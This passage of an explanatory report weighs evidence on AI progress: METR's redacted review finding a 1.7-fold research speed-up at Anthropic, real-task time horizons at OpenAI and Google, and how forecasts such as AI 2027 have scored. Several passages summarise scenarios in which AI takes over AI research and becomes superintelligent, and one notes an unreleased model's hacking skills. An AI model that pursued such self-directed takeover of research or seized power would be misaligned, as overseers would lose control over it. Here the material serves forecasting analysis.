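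Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

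Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Mowshowitz would also have preferred fewer redactions, but credits Anthropic with allowing the review at all and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. McCandlish promised that in the weeks after 5 November, Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress.

The missing evidence matters most for predicting what happens next. METR saw no sign that a lack of new algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. This bears directly on the objection that AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and says it isn't confident in its current view. Without the missing evidence, readers can't tell whether they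 would have drawn the same conclusion.

METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it would not have settled the matter. Access would, however, have let other researchers test whether METR's interpretation was the best one.

Anthropic's motives are mixed. It invited METR while preparing to sell shares, and faster progress might attract investors. But the finding that progress sped up also suggests that Anthropic's models may already have crossed one of its own safety thresholds, which is awkward for the company. METR has interests too, and notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

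### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam bases his case on records of how AI performed on real work that employees gave it. In September OpenAI published its agents' success rates by task length for January to July, and in November it extended the series and changed the method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering only one period, when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

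He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the tools the AI used. Such problems can greatly reduce the measured 80% horizon. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a fairly shallow success curve (β of 0.65 in METR's formula), that would cut the measured horizon to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

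Naam compares these results with time horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores. He finds gaps of 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, so the estimates, which are extrapolations rather than test results, must have been about nine hours and six hours. METR measured an 80% horizon of 186 minutes for Mythos Preview in the spring, which is only about 12 times OpenAI's figure. The true gap is probably larger than 12-fold, because OpenAI has released better models since.

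Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project, while specialists might work up to ten times as fast. A task that takes a newcomer five hours could then take an OpenAI researcher half an hour. A tenfold speedup would reduce the 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold, which is 1.7 doublings, or about seven months of progress if time horizons double every four months. Naam thinks the gaps are too large for this explanation, but the remainder isn't very large for an exponential trend.

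The level of METR's chart is less reliable than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and finds that doubling times change by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

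Naam's more important claim is that real task lengths are also growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth. The claim therefore rests on one company's data from June to October, and four months is too short to measure a growth rate well.

Results on OpenAI's longer tasks suggest faster growth. Between March and October, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, multiplying the odds of success by 2.85. If the steepness of the success curve, β, stayed the same, METR's formula implies that the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.85^(1/β). With β at 1, the horizon doubled every 4.6 months. With β at 0.65, which roughly fits both the 46% and Naam's 16 minutes, it doubled about every three months. Both rates are close to the benchmark trend.

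Naam could still be right about the 80% horizon. The success curve may have become shallower, with agents improving on long tasks while still failing some short ones, or most of the growth may have come before June. The 80% figure is more useful to an employer who needs reliable work. But OpenAI's data don't show that real-world progress was slow at every success rate.

Employees also change which tasks they give to AI. As models improve, people hand over harder work of the same length, so the success rate can stay flat. The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the models, if people learn which tasks the AI handles well and stop giving it the others. A benchmark avoids both problems because its tasks stay the same, but those tasks may be unlike real work.

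Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the AI completed successfully. If the expected phase shift requires AI that does research without people, the relevant time horizon is shorter than one estimated from the success rates alone.

METR and Naam agree more than their headlines suggest. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to messier work. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR also says it may be underestimating the acceleration, because Anthropic's index has sometimes risen more slowly than the real-world effects of Anthropic's models.

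Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published success rates like OpenAI's, while METR's review covered only Anthropic. So AI progress could have doubled its pace at one company while success rates on real tasks rose more slowly at another. If one company published both an index of its internal models and success rates on real tasks for the same months, we could see whether faster growth in the index leads to faster growth in success rates.

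## How published forecasts have scored

METR and Naam disagree about how fast AI is improving now. Forecasts are easier to judge than measurements of the present because anyone can check them once their date arrives, but only if the forecaster fixed the wording in advance. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 at all, but wishes the company had defined the term more precisely and made intermediate predictions.

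### Scores, baselines and pace

Forecasts also need probabilities, because a hit rate is hard to judge without them. The State of AI Report, a yearly review by an investor, has graded 69 of its own predictions, made without probabilities, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be impressive if each prediction had looked 20% likely, and poor if each had looked 80% likely.

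Graders can score probability forecasts with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

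The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in 2022 it asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier tournaments) whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025, so the groups' Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. This miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, though, because events with an 8.6% chance should happen about once in 12 times, and the institute chose this question from a tournament of 172 for its surprising result.

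A good score is weak evidence of skill if a simple rule would have scored as well. For a growing quantity, the usual rule is that the past growth rate continues, so a forecaster who does no better than this rule has shown only that the trend held.

Scenarios usually give dates and numbers without probabilities, so graders compare the pace of actual progress with the forecast pace. They divide the forecast time for some progress by the time it actually took. If a scenario forecast 12 months and the progress took 16, the actual pace was 75% of the forecast pace. At that pace, an event forecast for 24 months after the scenario's start would happen after 32 months.

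### AI 2027, graded by its own forecasters

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

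| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but perhaps not for the largest training run |
| Speed-up of software research from AI | On course for 1.9-fold by the end of 2026 | 17% of the forecast pace |

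The revenue forecast was close, but so was the simple rule. Tripling OpenAI's run rate from the end of 2024 also gives $18 billion.

The 65% depends on how the grades are combined. The 15 individual predictions have a mean grade of 75% and a median of 84%, which are higher because seven of the predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. The AI Futures Project averaged categories instead because it considered compute less important than capability. This lowered its own scenario's score, which is evidence of its honesty.

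Graders need fixed wording because a forecast's score can depend on which version they use. METR's 80% time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the chart the group had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 grade is fairer because readers saw the published chart in 2025.

Being on pace in early 2026 was also easier than staying on pace for the rest of the year. The same central run has the 80% horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February, so keeping up would have taken almost seven doublings in ten months. When the group's newer model is set to match the scenario's speed, it puts the horizon at about one working year by the same date. The two versions agree on when AI automates coding, but they differ by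 a factor of about 17 on the horizon, which is supposed to indicate that automation is approaching.

The group graded the scenario again in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's figure was about 75%, which would bring automated coding in mid-2027, while a pace of 60% would delay it to early 2028.

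The higher range may reflect a change in which predictions were graded rather than events catching up with the scenario. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group had dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which it had missed badly. Its largest remaining error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey it used. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

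Revenue has since moved well ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*, which had the leading company earning $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion by the end of October. The scenario's valuation of $2.5 trillion was too high, since Anthropic was probably worth about $1.5 trillion in early December.

The biggest reversal was in the grade for how much AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's report on Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, this had been one of the scenario's worst predictions. Much of that earlier shortfall arose because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up, not because growth was slow. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so both grades are less certain than the one for revenue.

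### Outside gradings

Outsiders haven't always been stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post from that autumn, judged that the scenario's August predictions had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. The scenario was only four months old in August, so a one-month delay means that four months of predicted progress took five, a pace of 80%. The post was also generous about coding, since the best SWE-bench score was still only 81% at the end of the year.

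FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists many parallels between the AI 2027 scenario and real events. FutureSearch helped produce the original timelines forecast, so it isn't a fully independent judge, though it was the most cautious of the forecasters involved. Some of the parallels are close. For example, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and the model's hacking skills emerged from general improvements in coding, much as in the scenario.

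Other matches are loose. In the scenario, "AI safety sympathizers" inside an AI company lose influence or their jobs in 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, a different event involving different people. A long story offers many chances for such matches, and FutureSearch admits that it can't count how many details were right. Its own median forecast for when AI will outperform the best human coders moved by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

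Naam is much harsher, calculating that the original scenario overestimates the length of real-work tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Part of the gap again comes from timing people who were new to the work, and Kokotajlo's group had warned that benchmark times could differ from real ones.

A forum scorecard graded eight claims from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* two years after its publication. It rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong claim was that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead; Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. One of the open claims was that AI would do the work of an AI researcher. The claims about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence were too early to judge.

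### What the expert panels expected

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner are known for expecting fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a much broader group for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the AI industry and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. The median isn't a consensus, because about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

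The panel has so far tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Panelists expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

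Extrapolating the trend would have done better. The best starting point most panelists had was Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 70 minutes in February. To reach the panel's forecast of 3 or 3.5 hours by December, the horizon would have to double every seven to eight months. METR's trend since 2019 gives about 3.7 hours for the same date, and its trend since 2023 gives about 6.8 hours. The panel therefore expected growth to slow, although it had been speeding up.

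The Forecasting Research Institute saw the same pattern in an earlier survey, which included a question on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Some forecasts have overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a different survey, run by the website AI Digest. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey's respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, seven points too high, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

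### Forecasts of general AI

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, despite rapid progress in AI. Forecasters who simply followed the capability curves would have moved their dates steadily earlier as the curves got steeper. Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, with a median of August 2028. The harder question requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car, and faster progress in coding is little evidence that such a robot will arrive sooner.

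AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers on when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, although training compute grew enormously in that time. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the median fell to 2047. The researchers seem to have responded more to being able to try ChatGPT than to years of growth in compute that they could have extrapolated.

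Answers to the 2023 survey also depended heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The gap suggests that many respondents hadn't worked out a consistent view of when general AI would arrive.

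Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another forecaster in his group, follow the curves much more closely, but their dates have moved both earlier and later. In April 2025 Lifland expected AI to outperform the best human coders by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts since then for the Automated Coder, a similar but slightly easier milestone. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding.

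| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision came only partly from the time-horizon trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

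In August the group estimated the date by extrapolating time horizons, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods gave him nearly the same answer "independently", and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to every method himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

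Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic overturned the forecast. Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the 1.7-fold increase his group now infers. He and his colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027. Lifland's median for that milestone had been around 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Agreement between the three methods had shown that Kokotajlo's assumptions were consistent with one another, but not that they were right.

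### Doubting the curves, or doubting what follows

The expert panel's forecasts can help separate doubts about the trends from doubts about their consequences. The panel's median date for general AI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The superforecasters' median is 2047. The panel's definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

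If time horizons double only every seven to eight months, as the panel expects, the 80% horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 to a full working year of 2,000 hours in early 2032. That is 18 years before the experts' median date, so scepticism about the current growth rate explains only a small part of why their date is so late. They must also expect the curve to flatten, or doubt that an AI with a one-year time horizon on software tasks could do most other jobs.

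The forecasts don't show which of these doubts is larger, but other evidence suggests that the step from capability to consequence matters a great deal. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters said what they would expect to happen if AI achieved certain hypothetical test results. Specifying the results removed disagreement about capability trends, but the respondents still disagreed about how much AI progress would speed up and how that would affect society. With only 18 respondents, the survey is too small to estimate how common each view is.

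Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, gives two such reasons in a January 2026 Guardian report, which Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relays in Romanian. He says many people had moved their forecasts later over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance is. He also expects real-world inertia to delay any complete change in society. Neither reason requires progress on benchmarks to slow.

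The panel has underestimated benchmark scores, but that isn't evidence that it has also underestimated how much those scores matter. The doubts may still turn out to be wrong, since people who are too cautious about one may be too cautious about the other.

### Near-term levels and the phase shift

Forecasters have tested many predictions made a year or two ahead, such as next year's revenue or the best score on a coding test. Fast-progress forecasts have done fairly well on these, though their dates have usually been somewhat too early. Their prediction of a phase shift, in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes many times faster, has not yet been confirmed.

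Successful forecasts of AI capability or spending are strong evidence for an intelligence explosion only if people who doubt one expected different results, and mostly they expected similar ones. Suppose someone who expects an explosion gives a benchmark forecast a 60% chance of coming true, and someone who expects steady growth gives it 50%. If it comes true, the odds in favour of an explosion rise by a factor of only 1.2. An October 2025 post on Alexander's blog, archived in Scene Wiki's *AI 2027*, similarly argues that the scenario's early successes came from extrapolating benchmarks and so provide little evidence for its later claims.

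Good forecasts of the inputs don't guarantee a good forecast of the result either. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra extrapolated compute trends to predict when AI would transform the economy. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that she came close on spending and on compute per dollar, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65, which was enough to throw off the whole forecast. Most of this error came from relying on one study of an easy task.

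The speed-up that METR reports at Anthropic is more relevant than another benchmark score, because a theory of steady growth doesn't predict it. It supports the general idea that AI will accelerate AI research, but it hardly supports anyone's published numbers. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and 1.7 was very unlikely under Kokotajlo's model. Forecasters who were surprised by how fast the feedback grew don't yet have a model that can predict where it leads. A twofold speed-up could also come from a one-time improvement in tools, after which progress continues at a new steady rate.

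Forecasts for 2027 will soon provide a clearer test. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If no AI can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, a 65% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.42 and a 35% forecast will have a score of 0.12. If one can, the scores will be reversed. If companies or governments deliberately slow development by much, the forecast by Lifland and colleagues can't be scored.
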